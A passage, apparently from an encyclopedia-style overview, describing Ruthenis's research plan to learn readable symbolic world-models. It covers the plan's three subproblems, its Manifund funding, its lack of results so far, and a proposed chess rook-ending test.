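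Earlier attempts to learn symbolic models did badly, and Ruthenis blames the search. A small change to a program often breaks it, while a small change to a network's weights usually makes it only slightly better or worse, which gives training a direction to follow. Ruthenis therefore plans to let the search use any method, including neural networks, as long as its final product is symbolic. The explanation for the earlier failures is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the new search would succeed.

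*Research Agenda* divides the work into three problems. The first is to learn a general concept from many examples, and Ruthenis considers the theory for this well developed. The second is to recognise a known concept in an unfamiliar form. This problem had no formal definition when the plan appeared. The third is to sort raw data into suitable sets of examples. It arises because learning a concept requires recognising its examples, which in turn requires knowing the concept. In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3*, which is about this problem, Ruthenis reports having done little work on it.

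On the funding site Manifund, Ruthenis called the underlying assumptions fairly solid but accepted that the theory might not work out, or that other people might build very capable AI by other means first. The project had received about $102,000 in donations there by October 2026, but it has not yet produced a readable model of any large domain. A first test could cover only the rook ending instead of the whole world. Given the positions and a limit on computing time, the method would have to come up with concepts that chess players recognise, without an expert to supply them.
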